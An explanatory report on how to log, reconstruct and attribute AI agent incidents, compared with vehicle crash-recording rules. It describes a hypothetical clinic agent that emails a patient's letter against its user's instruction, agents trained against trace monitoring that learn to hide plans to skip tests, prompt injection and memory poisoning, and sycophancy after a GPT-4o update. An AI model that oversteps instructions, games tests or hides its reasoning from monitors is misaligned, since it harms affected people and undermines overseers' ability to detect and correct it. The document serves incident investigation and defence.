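*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent list of log contents, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry. It deals with security incidents, in which an attacker compromises an agent, but notes that its description of the agent could also be used for accidents. Its central recommendation is to describe an incident as a trajectory, the whole sequence of steps that led to the harmful state. A report on an older AI system often needed only one input and one output. For the clinic letter, those would be the manager's request and "The letter to the insurer is ready", and together they would look like a success.

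The log should contain everything the model received at each step, because the user's words are only a small part of it. Some of the rest may soon be lost, as when a malicious instruction is on a web page for a few minutes or a patient's file changes the next day. Pustozerova and colleagues would accept a version number for outside data that stays fixed, but they want a full copy where no version exists or where the agent can edit the data. They also want a record of every read from and write to the agent's memory, since an attacker can plant text there in one session that affects a later one.

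For each tool call, the log needs to record the exact tool, the arguments the agent supplied and the response. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the tool was broken, or whether the agent chose the wrong tool, supplied a bad argument or made sensible calls in a bad order. Ezell and colleagues add the tool's state before and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and how the agent got access to the tool. If save_draft had stored the letter and then wrongly returned an error, only a record of the drafts folder would show that the letter had been saved.

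When an agent operates a browser, the raw records may show only that it clicked at a certain point on the screen, but an investigator needs to know that it clicked "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues call this a semantic gap and treat it as an open research problem. Screenshots help, but they may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session, as Ezell and colleagues point out.

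The log should record every filter decision, including decisions to let something through. If it recorded only blocked actions, it would have no entry for the clinic's mail filter, and an investigator might conclude that no filter had run. The reason for each decision matters as much as the decision, because "recipient on file" points directly to the weakness.

When a person approves an action, the log also needs to record both the click and the text on the screen at the time. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the autonomy that a system's design allows from the autonomy the agent had during the incident. If the manager had clicked "approve" on a pop-up window, believing that it would save a draft, the incident would be mainly a problem of interface design.

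Timestamps can put events in the wrong order, since the model, the tools and the mail server may run on different machines whose clocks disagree. If the drafting tool's clock were ten seconds fast, the tool would record its error at 09:14:59, five seconds after the email. An investigator would then think the agent had sent the letter without first failing to draft it, and would look for a very different cause. A sequence number on each record, or a code identifying the step that triggered it, protects against this.

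Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports that in August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, similarly warned that ordinary computer logs can be useless in a real incident if they arrive late, lack key details, have unreliable timestamps or consist of summaries that prove inadequate under investigation. A summary of the clinic session might read "agent prepared letter and delivered it to insurer", which would be accurate but omit everything that made the event an incident.

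More logging isn't always better. Pustozerova and colleagues would record authentication tokens, the digital keys that give an agent access to accounts, so that investigators can trace who did what. But anyone who stole a log full of working tokens could use them to get into those accounts. Recording a code that identifies each token without reproducing it should serve the same purpose with less risk. No one yet knows how much activity before and after an incident a log must cover, which they list as an open question.

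The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but Pustozerova and colleagues observe that it does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

### When one agent passes work to another

Many agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own instructions, tools and message list. Suppose the clinic's assistant had written the letter and passed it to a correspondence sub-agent with the message "Get this letter to the insurer." The sub-agent would have emailed it as asked, and its own log would show no error, because the assistant's message left out the manager's instruction.

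To find that fault, an investigator needs the messages between the agents and an identifier that links both logs to the manager's request. Pustozerova and colleagues call for recording the full chain of delegation, back to the person or agent that began the task, and the identity behind each tool call. An agent may act with a user's permissions or under its own account. An investigator who doesn't know which can't tell whether the agent bypassed an access control or had too much access.

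They also warn that an incident can arise from the interaction of components that each work as intended. Reconstructing such an incident requires logs from every component and someone able to combine them, which may be difficult if several companies run the components.

### What ordinary monitoring misses

Companies already monitor their networks, devices and user accounts, but those records may not be enough to reconstruct an AI incident. NIST Internal Report 8621 covers a May workshop on AI incident management with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop found such monitoring may not capture prompt injection (commands hidden in material that the agent reads), changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorized actions by an agent. The clinic letter would also go unnoticed, because on the network it was an ordinary email from the clinic to an insurer it already dealt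 with.

The participants prioritized "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning automatic records of activity that conventional security tools may not detect. They also asked for common formats for documenting incidents. NIST is considering an update to its log-management guidance that would cover telemetry, the origin of data and forensic evidence, but the plan has no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. A NIST (2026) report from March, based on three workshops and a literature review, had already recorded repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

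One advantage of ordinary records is that the agent doesn't write them. The October federal practices name four layers to monitor: the model, the harness around it, the host computer and the network. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. He recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on the log of the system that received the action. The advice is sound, although his company sells security services. The clinic's mail provider would have its own record of the email, and comparing it with the agent's log could reveal that the log was incomplete or that someone had altered it.

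### Reading, replaying and re-running

An investigator can use a log to read what happened, replay the recorded steps, or run the model again. People sometimes call all three "reproducing" an incident, although investigators use them to answer different questions.

Reading a log means following its records in order, as with the clinic letter. The records must be complete and their order reliable, but the reader doesn't need access to the model. For many incidents, reading the log will be enough to establish what the agent did, though perhaps not why.

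Replaying means sending recorded outputs through the software again without asking the model for new ones. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder with a "mocked" replay, which uses the stored results of tool calls in place of live ones. If the replay departs from the record, it stops and returns an error. The paper describes its author's own tool and presents no new experiments, so it is better evidence of the design than of its performance. By default, the agent carries on if the recorder fails. This keeps a logging fault from interrupting work, but it also means investigators can't treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

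Replay is a safe way to test repairs. The clinic's supplier could run the proposed email from record 5 through a stricter filter and confirm that the filter blocks it, without emailing anyone. The test wouldn't show what the agent would have done next, because the log contains no response to a blocked email. The agent might have stopped or looked for another way to deliver the letter.

To find out, the supplier would have to re-run the model on the stored input and let it generate new steps. This requires the same model version and settings, and an environment in which the drafting tool fails in the same way. The October practices ask organisations to preserve model weights and the surrounding environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Even under these conditions, the model may not repeat what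 it did.

### Why the same input can give a different output

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same text.

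In September 2025, for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

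The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result:

- (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10^20.
- 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab found that when a model generates text, the server produces exactly the same results if it is given exactly the same set of requests. Many engineers had blamed variation in a model's output on parallel processor cores finishing the enormous number of additions for each token in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this doesn't happen during text generation.

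A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the set of requests varies. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums, so a busier server may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different probabilities. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can reverse their ranking, and every later token is then based on different text.

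An investigator would thus need to know how many other people were using the server at 09:14, which no log of a single session contains. The researchers rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affects the order in which numbers are added. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the new code. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% after adding the method to SGLang, a program for running models. SGLang also lets an operator fix the random seed for each request, which makes output repeatable at temperatures above zero.

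Few developers are likely to accept that drawback for every customer, though it may be reasonable for safety tests or for agents with access to bank accounts. The method also has to be on when the incident happens. If an investigator switches it on afterwards, the model will give the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the original. Thinking Machines Lab adds that changing the hardware or software version can also alter the results.

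Re-running is still worthwhile if investigators treat it as an experiment and repeat it many times. Suppose the clinic's agent would send the letter in 1% of runs. Ten re-runs would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), and investigators would need roughly 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A developer that re-runs an incident a few times and reports that it "could not reproduce" the behaviour has therefore shown very little.

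Repeated runs can also test causes. The supplier could rerun the session several hundred times unchanged, then several hundred more with the manager's instruction repeated beside the error message. If the agent sent the letter much less often in the second set, that would suggest it was no longer taking the instruction into account by the time the tool failed. If the rate stayed the same, a faulty choice between goals would be the more likely explanation.

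### Why a reasoning trace is not proof

Such experiments are worth running even though record 4 already contains a reason in plain English. The record is good evidence that the model produced those words before it sent the email, but weaker evidence that the words describe what caused the email.

Written reasoning doesn't always match the process behind an action, and training can widen the gap. Ezell and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found a plan to skip tests in an OpenAI agent's trace. When the researchers strongly trained models against writing such passages, the models could learn to hide the misbehaviour. A trace that shows no misbehaviour is therefore less reassuring if the developer trained the model to produce such traces, so investigators should ask whether the developer did this.

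Traces are still useful. A trace that contains a harmful plan, followed by actions that carry it out, is strong grounds for further inquiry. A trace that omits something is much harder to interpret. The clinic agent's trace contains no mention of the instruction not to send, but that instruction may still have affected the model's output.

Incident-response guidance for AI has begun to allow for this uncertainty. Japan's AI Safety Institute lists "unobservable decision rationales" among the problems that existing incident-response frameworks don't adequately address. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect. A form that requires one root cause could lead companies to copy a sentence from the trace and present it as the cause.

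An investigator with access to the model can test whether a reason stated in the trace affected the model's decision. In the clinic case, they could restore the session to the moment after the drafting error, remove the sentence about the insurer's need for the letter, and rerun the model from there several hundred times. If the agent emailed the letter just as often without the sentence, the stated reason probably had little to do with the decision. If it mostly stopped and reported the error, the sentence probably mattered. Without such a test, a careful report would say only that the model wrote the sentence and leave the cause open.

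## What deployment records add

The clinic's log shows that the agent emailed the letter, but not why it was able to. Suppose that two days earlier, the clinic's software supplier had released an update giving the agent permission to send email. Before the update, the same request and drafting failure would have ended with an error message, or with the letter on the manager's screen. The update appears in the supplier's release history, but not in any of the seven log records.

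A deployment record shows which model version, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards were in force, where and when. It includes the release history. An event log covers one session, but thousands of sessions may share the conditions described in a deployment record, so the supplier can store each configuration once and put a short code for it in the log of each session that used it.

### The same output in different settings

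The same send_email call can have very different consequences depending on where an agent makes it. On the supplier's test server, which has a dummy mail system, the call is a useful test failure and no patient data leaves the company. At a clinic where a person approves every outgoing email, it is probably a near miss. At the clinic in the example, it disclosed a patient's details before the manager had checked the letter.

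The type of user also matters. Telling a hospital pharmacist the dangerous dose of a common painkiller is routine, but giving the same answer in an app for teenagers could contribute to a death.

A deployment record should therefore contain at least these fields:

| Field | Why it matters for the clinic letter |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model and scaffolding version | Another version might have stopped when drafting failed |
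| System prompt | It may have told the agent to finish every task |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Investigators need them to re-run the session |
| Tools and permissions | The agent could send email only after the update |
| Active safeguards | The mail filter checked the recipient and nothing else |
| Degree of human approval | Nobody had to approve an outgoing email |
| Type of user and sector | The letter contained health information |
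| Region | Privacy and reporting laws differ by place |
| Public, internal or test use | A real insurer received the letter |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much some of this information helps. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the step at which it became inevitable. An AI agent then tried to identify both from the records. With all the information available, it found the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the configuration data and the system's design documents and code, those figures fell to 57% and 23%. Removing the inputs to each step instead lowered them to 56% and 19%.

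The failures were in benchmark tasks such as web research and software repair, so the percentages may not apply to real incidents. But the experiment shows that configuration data can help locate a fault even when an investigator has every input and output.

### Finding causes in a change log

A change log lists each alteration to a system with its date and time. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree), shows why investigators need one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

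Within six days, a person using "GPT-4o" could have received answers from the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised prompt, and then the old model again. The product name on a transcript wouldn't distinguish these versions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact model and system version, partly so that investigators can group incidents that the same system caused.

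A single flattering answer would also have attracted little attention, since chatbots had flattered people before. But when many complaints start soon after the same release, they suggest that the release is responsible. OpenAI could then withdraw it without knowing exactly what was wrong.

The change log was less helpful for finding the cause within the release, because the release combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI particularly suspected a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Testing this properly would probably require training several versions of the model, each omitting one change, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a test.

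A good change log also records why a company approved a change. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update. An investigator who knew this would recommend changing the launch process as well as the training signal. OpenAI also admitted that it had included too little detail about the changes in its public release notes, which made it harder for outsiders to connect the complaints to the update.

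Grok's unprompted replies about South Africa in May 2025 had a much simpler cause. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such reply, to a question about a baseball player's salary. From that exchange alone, an investigator might suspect bad training data or a fault in how Grok retrieved other people's posts.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, attributed the replies to an unauthorized change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. The remedy was therefore tighter control over who could edit the prompt, and xAI had no need to retrain the model. But as VentureBeat noted, xAI didn't publish the wording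 of the change, name the person who made it or explain how it got past review.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. Within two months, that public record proved incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, which the Grok team traced to a code update on 7 July that had brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the team said it had run experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

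Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. xAI updated the history by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. The same advice applies to private change logs, because staff can only record the changes they know about, and in July the harmful instructions came back as a side effect of a code update.

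Change logs can also rule causes out. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate problems in its coding agent in spring 2026:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the agent used less reasoning by default.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of the code.

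Each problem affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. With the dates, an investigator could tell that a bad answer on 12 April had some other cause, but only if the user had installed the version that fixed the bug. The deployment record therefore has to include the software version on the user's machine as well as the model version.

### Counting incidents against use

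An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of use. Road-safety researchers, for example, divide crashes by miles driven. For AI, the simplest measure of use is the number of sessions that ran the same configuration.

Suppose the clinic's supplier runs two versions of the model over the following six months and counts the letters each sends against a user's instructions.

| | Version A | Version B |
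| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted letters | 40 | 12 |
| All sessions | 800,000 | 60,000 |
| Letters per 100,000 sessions | 5 | 20 |
| Sessions with permission to send email | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| Letters per 100,000 sessions with that permission | 50 | 40 |

Version B sent unwanted letters at four times version A's rate per session, although version A sent more in total. At version A's rate, version B would have sent about 3 letters instead of 12, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

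An agent without permission to send email can't send an unwanted letter. Half of version B's sessions had the permission, compared with a tenth of version A's. Among sessions with the permission, the two versions sent unwanted letters at similar rates. At version A's rate, version B would have sent 15. It sent 12, which is not evidence that either version is safer. The supplier should look first at the email permission, and it could learn this only by linking session counts to configurations.

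The counts may not be comparable. If the supplier warned clinics about version B, staff there may have checked their sent mail more carefully and reported more letters.

The choice of denominator also affects how serious an incident looks, and a single average can hide differences between hours, users and platforms. In August 2025, a bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Yet about 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

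Anthropic also admitted that it had no clear way to connect complaints to each of its recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, its engineers didn't immediately suspect that day's routine change to how it spread requests across servers. A change log should therefore cover servers and routing as well as models and prompts.

Privacy rules slowed the same investigation by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations. Most fields in deployment records contain nothing a user typed. A developer could therefore count complaints by version, server and region without opening a conversation, and then ask to read only the few that matter.

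### Who holds which part

The clinic case could involve a manager, the supplier, a cloud provider that runs the model, and the company that developed it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single party can see every sign of harm in arrangements like this. A likely division of the evidence is:

| Party | Likely to hold | Likely to lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | The request, the reply, account settings and the access they granted | Model and scaffolding versions |
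| Application company | System prompt, tools, permissions, approval rules and release history | Changes in the model's training |
| Cloud provider | Which servers handled the requests, and how many there were | Why the application company made a change |
| Model developer | Training history, model versions and its own safeguards | What happened after a tool call left the model |

Contracts can change this division, especially for the cloud provider. In the clinic case, only the supplier knows who approved the email permission and whether anyone tested it with a broken drafting tool. The developer might still have a clue, because the model's input lists the available tools, so send_email would first appear in stored inputs on the day of the release.

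The developer loses that clue under zero data retention, a contract by which it doesn't store a customer's inputs and outputs by default. It still has its own version history, but it can't match a version to what the agent read and did. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases and suggest that strict eligibility rules for these contracts could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. The application company could also help by keeping its own logs, since they might be the only ones.

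The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may receive no data on its use. The user or hosting company chooses the system prompt, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) noted of models from DeepSeek and Meta. The host may also have trained the model further, so the model's name is weak evidence of what was running. A better record would include a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

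### When several agents are involved

Agents that share a task often come from different companies (Srinivasan, 2026). If another company ran the clinic's correspondence agent, the supplier's records might show that the assistant sent a misleading message, while the other company's records might show a recent change in email permissions. An investigator who had only one company's records would probably blame the wrong company, or only one of the two at fault.

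To join the records, investigators have to know which agent took each action. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identifier for each agent instance, meaning a model running for a particular user with its own history, tools and memory. A separate process would link the instance to a legally responsible person or company, whose identity could be visible only to authorized parties. The insurer could then report the clinic's email using the agent's identifier, without knowing who built the agent. The identifiers would have to be widely adopted, because they are useless to recipients whose systems don't recognise them.

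Even with a joined record, finding the decisive error is difficult. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues tested automated methods on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Results have improved since. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model converts each log into a map of which steps reused earlier work, and a second agent traces the error backwards through the map, checking each link against the original log. With Claude Opus 5, the method found 71.2% of responsible agents and 55.2% of decisive steps on one set of failures. Given only the plain log, the same model found 46.4% of the steps, so the map accounts for only part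 of the improvement over 2025. On a harder set, the full method found 29.3% of steps. This accuracy is enough to suggest where an investigator should look first, but far too low to decide which company was at fault.

Part of the difficulty is that a failure may have no single correct attribution, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues. Suppose the supplier had added a checking agent to compare each outgoing email with the user's request, and it let the letter through. Chen and colleagues would assign the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. An engineer might reasonably blame the assistant that left out the manager's instruction. Chen and colleagues' own experts worked separately with full records, and their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

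An incident can occur without any agent malfunctioning. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, give the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose without explicit coordination. They object that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes that one system causes each incident. Each fuel company's deployment record could show an approved configuration working as designed. To find the cause, an investigator would have to compare several competitors' records from the same period.

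## How model logs differ from vehicle crash data

Lawmakers have said little so far about which fields an AI agent's log must contain. Car regulators specified the fields for crash recorders two decades ago, and since 2021 the US government has also collected thousands of crash reports from companies that build automated cars. The recorder rules and the reporting program are both natural precedents for AI, although a crash and an AI incident leave very different evidence.

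An event data recorder saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. UN Regulation 157 requires some automated cars to record whether software or a person was driving. The Standing General Order, a US federal order, makes companies report crashes in which automated driving was switched on.

### The event data recorder

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the American rules for these recorders in 2006, as Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Carmakers don't have to install a recorder, but any recorder they install must comply with the rules.

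The recorder continuously overwrites a temporary memory and keeps the contents only when something triggers it. The trigger is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the required data include:

- speed, accelerator position and whether the brake was on, in the seconds before the crash
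- whether the driver was wearing a seat belt, one second before
- the change in speed during the crash, 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second
- the time each front airbag took to deploy
- whether the recorder finished saving the file

Almost every entry in a vehicle crash record is a number or a yes-or-no value. Part 563 does not require the recorder to save the car's location, the date or the driver's identity.

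Most recorders currently have to cover only the five seconds before a crash at two readings a second, or about ten readings of the car's speed. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings. A study had found that five seconds covered less than 1% of the total time of events at intersections, so a recording could easily begin after the driver had run a red light. NHTSA expects 20 seconds to cover up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection.

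The longer recording window was due to apply to vehicles built from September 2027, but NHTSA postponed it in May 2026 after carmakers objected. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. The upgrade costs an estimated $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, but carmakers said some models would need extensive redesign and that they might switch off recorders they couldn't redesign in time. Part 563 would have allowed this, because it applies only to cars that have a working recorder. A logging standard for AI would have the same weakness if it applied only to companies that already keep logs.

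### Recording who was driving

An event data recorder can show that a car braked too late, but not whether a person or the software was responsible for braking. UN Regulation 157 deals with this problem for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over.

A car with such a system must have a second recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the driving system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre, or detected a collision or a severe fault. Each entry has a date and time and, where relevant, a reason, such as the driver turning the wheel. According to NHTSA, the first recorder provides a time series for reconstructing a crash, while the second provides timestamped flags that distinguish human from machine operation.

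The UN working group on event data recorders (EDRs) and data storage systems for automated driving (DSSAD) aims to establish the cause of a crash and identify the status of the driving system and the driver, according to Doherty's *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (2021). GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, agreed that the data could also help to settle liability but that this was not the main goal. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval body, expects manufacturers to explain how to download the data (*Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*).

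The United States has no equivalent requirement. When an engineering group asked for one in 2026, NHTSA replied that adding one would need a separate rulemaking. The UN has been drafting a broader regulation for automated driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes British work on a dataset for that regulation that would serve both safety monitoring and incident investigation. GRVA has moved its guidance on data storage into an annex of the new regulation, and Sweden has asked whether Regulation 157 will change to match.

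Of the three vehicle instruments, this one could probably be adapted best to AI agents. A short list of flags could show when an agent gained a permission, when it asked a person for approval, whether the person approved, and when a safeguard was off. In the clinic example, the flags would show that the agent gained permission to send email two days before it sent the letter, and that nobody approved the email. They would contain nothing about the patient. They also wouldn't show why the agent sent the letter, so they could supplement a full log but not replace it.

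### The Standing General Order

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since 16 June 2025 and covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but a person must supervise it constantly. Automated driving systems, at Levels 3 to 5, do all of the driving, at least in some conditions.

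A crash is reportable if it happened on a public road in the United States and the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The deadlines depend on how serious the crash was and which system the car had.

| Deadline | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 calendar days after notice | Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing | The same, except towing |
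| 15th of the month after notice | Other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000; below that, only if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | No report |
| 15th of the month after new information | Update to a five-day report | Update to a five-day report |

Under the order, a company has notice once it receives any information from any source, such as a news report or a customer's complaint, even if it has not verified it. The deadline therefore starts earlier than under the state AI laws, where it runs from discovery or from facts that support a reasonable belief. The damage thresholds differ even more. An automated car that causes $1,001 of damage can trigger a report, while the property-damage threshold for a catastrophic risk in the AI laws is $1 billion.

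The form has fields for the car's make, model and identification number, the version of the automation, whether it was engaged, and whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system was designed for). Other fields cover the road, the object the car hit, the car's movement before the crash, damage, airbags, the most severe alleged injury, and what data are available. A free-text narrative describes what happened before, during and after the crash.

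Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the automation version, the design domain and the narrative confidential, but no other fields. NHTSA publishes most of the rest every month. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency immediately about the most notable crashes, before filing the form. Before setting a deadline in hours, the designers of an AI reporting scheme should ask how quickly the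 recipient will act on a report.

The order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA needs periodic approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the information. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sought approval for three more years, and the decision was then pending. The agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

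### What went wrong with the crash reports

NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports and updates a year from some 110 companies, and estimates that each takes about two hours. The reports have led to numerous investigations and revealed several problems that an AI scheme would probably share.

Some companies don't learn of crashes promptly, or at all. Automated cars usually send detailed data to the company that runs them, but most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and many transmit little. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data may therefore report more crashes than one that relies on hearing from its customers. Likewise, an AI developer that monitors its agents closely would find more incidents and could look less safe than a careless competitor.

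Ford collected data to evaluate BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, but had not designed the collection to report crashes. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, which cites federal investigators, Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another when the investigators contacted it, a month after the crash. The order's deadline starts when a company receives notice of a crash, so neither delay would have made a report late.

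The non-profit Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to identify and report crashes if they can receive data from their cars or monitor them. An equivalent requirement would suit AI developers that already scan logs for misuse, since they could search for control incidents at the same time. It would be harder to apply where customers have zero data retention.

Duplicate reports caused the opposite problem. A carmaker, a software developer and a fleet operator could each report the same crash, and NHTSA found that the extra reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. Since June 2025, one company's report has generally been enough unless another company has materially different information. The published data include a code that links reports of the same crash, but NHTSA warns that the code can be wrong or missing if a company enters the vehicle identification number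 incorrectly. An AI incident can involve even more companies, and they would need a shared identifier from the start.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tried to use the data to compare highly automated cars with human drivers. IIHS (2026) excluded a quarter of the unique records it examined because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remainder as less serious than the crashes people typically report to police, which left roughly one record in six. The excluded records could still be useful for finding defects, but a raw count of reports is a poor measure of safety.

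IIHS also asked for monthly mileage by location, since the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. NHTSA declined, saying the order is an early-warning system and was not designed for comparing companies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is a reasonable position for an agency looking for defects, but without mileage the public can't calculate crash rates. AI developers could probably supply session counts more easily than carmakers can add up the mileage of privately owned cars.

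Critics also object that some companies have withheld the entire narrative, which is often the only field that describes how a crash unfolded. IIHS asked NHTSA to ban this, and Consumer Reports argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA kept its existing rule, under which it reviews companies' confidentiality claims.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 reporting, exclude minor damage, allow five business days to report, and count a system as engaged only if it was on within five seconds of the crash. Its best argument was that the two-hour estimate of the work involved covers only the reports a company files, although staff must check every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. The Alliance also complained that the data lack context without mileage, but its requested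 changes did not include mileage reporting.

NHTSA kept the order as it was. It defended the 30-second window by citing the time a handover takes and drivers' possible confusion about who is in control. Under the Alliance's proposal, a company would not have to report a crash if its software returned control to an unprepared driver ten seconds before the collision. NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

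### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order then required. The report left out the dragging, even though employees had already seen it on the taxi's video. A second report, due within ten days, left it out too.

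California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its vehicles. The state's Public Utilities Commission later imposed a $112,500 penalty. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept extra reporting requirements. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its permits almost certainly cost Cruise far more.

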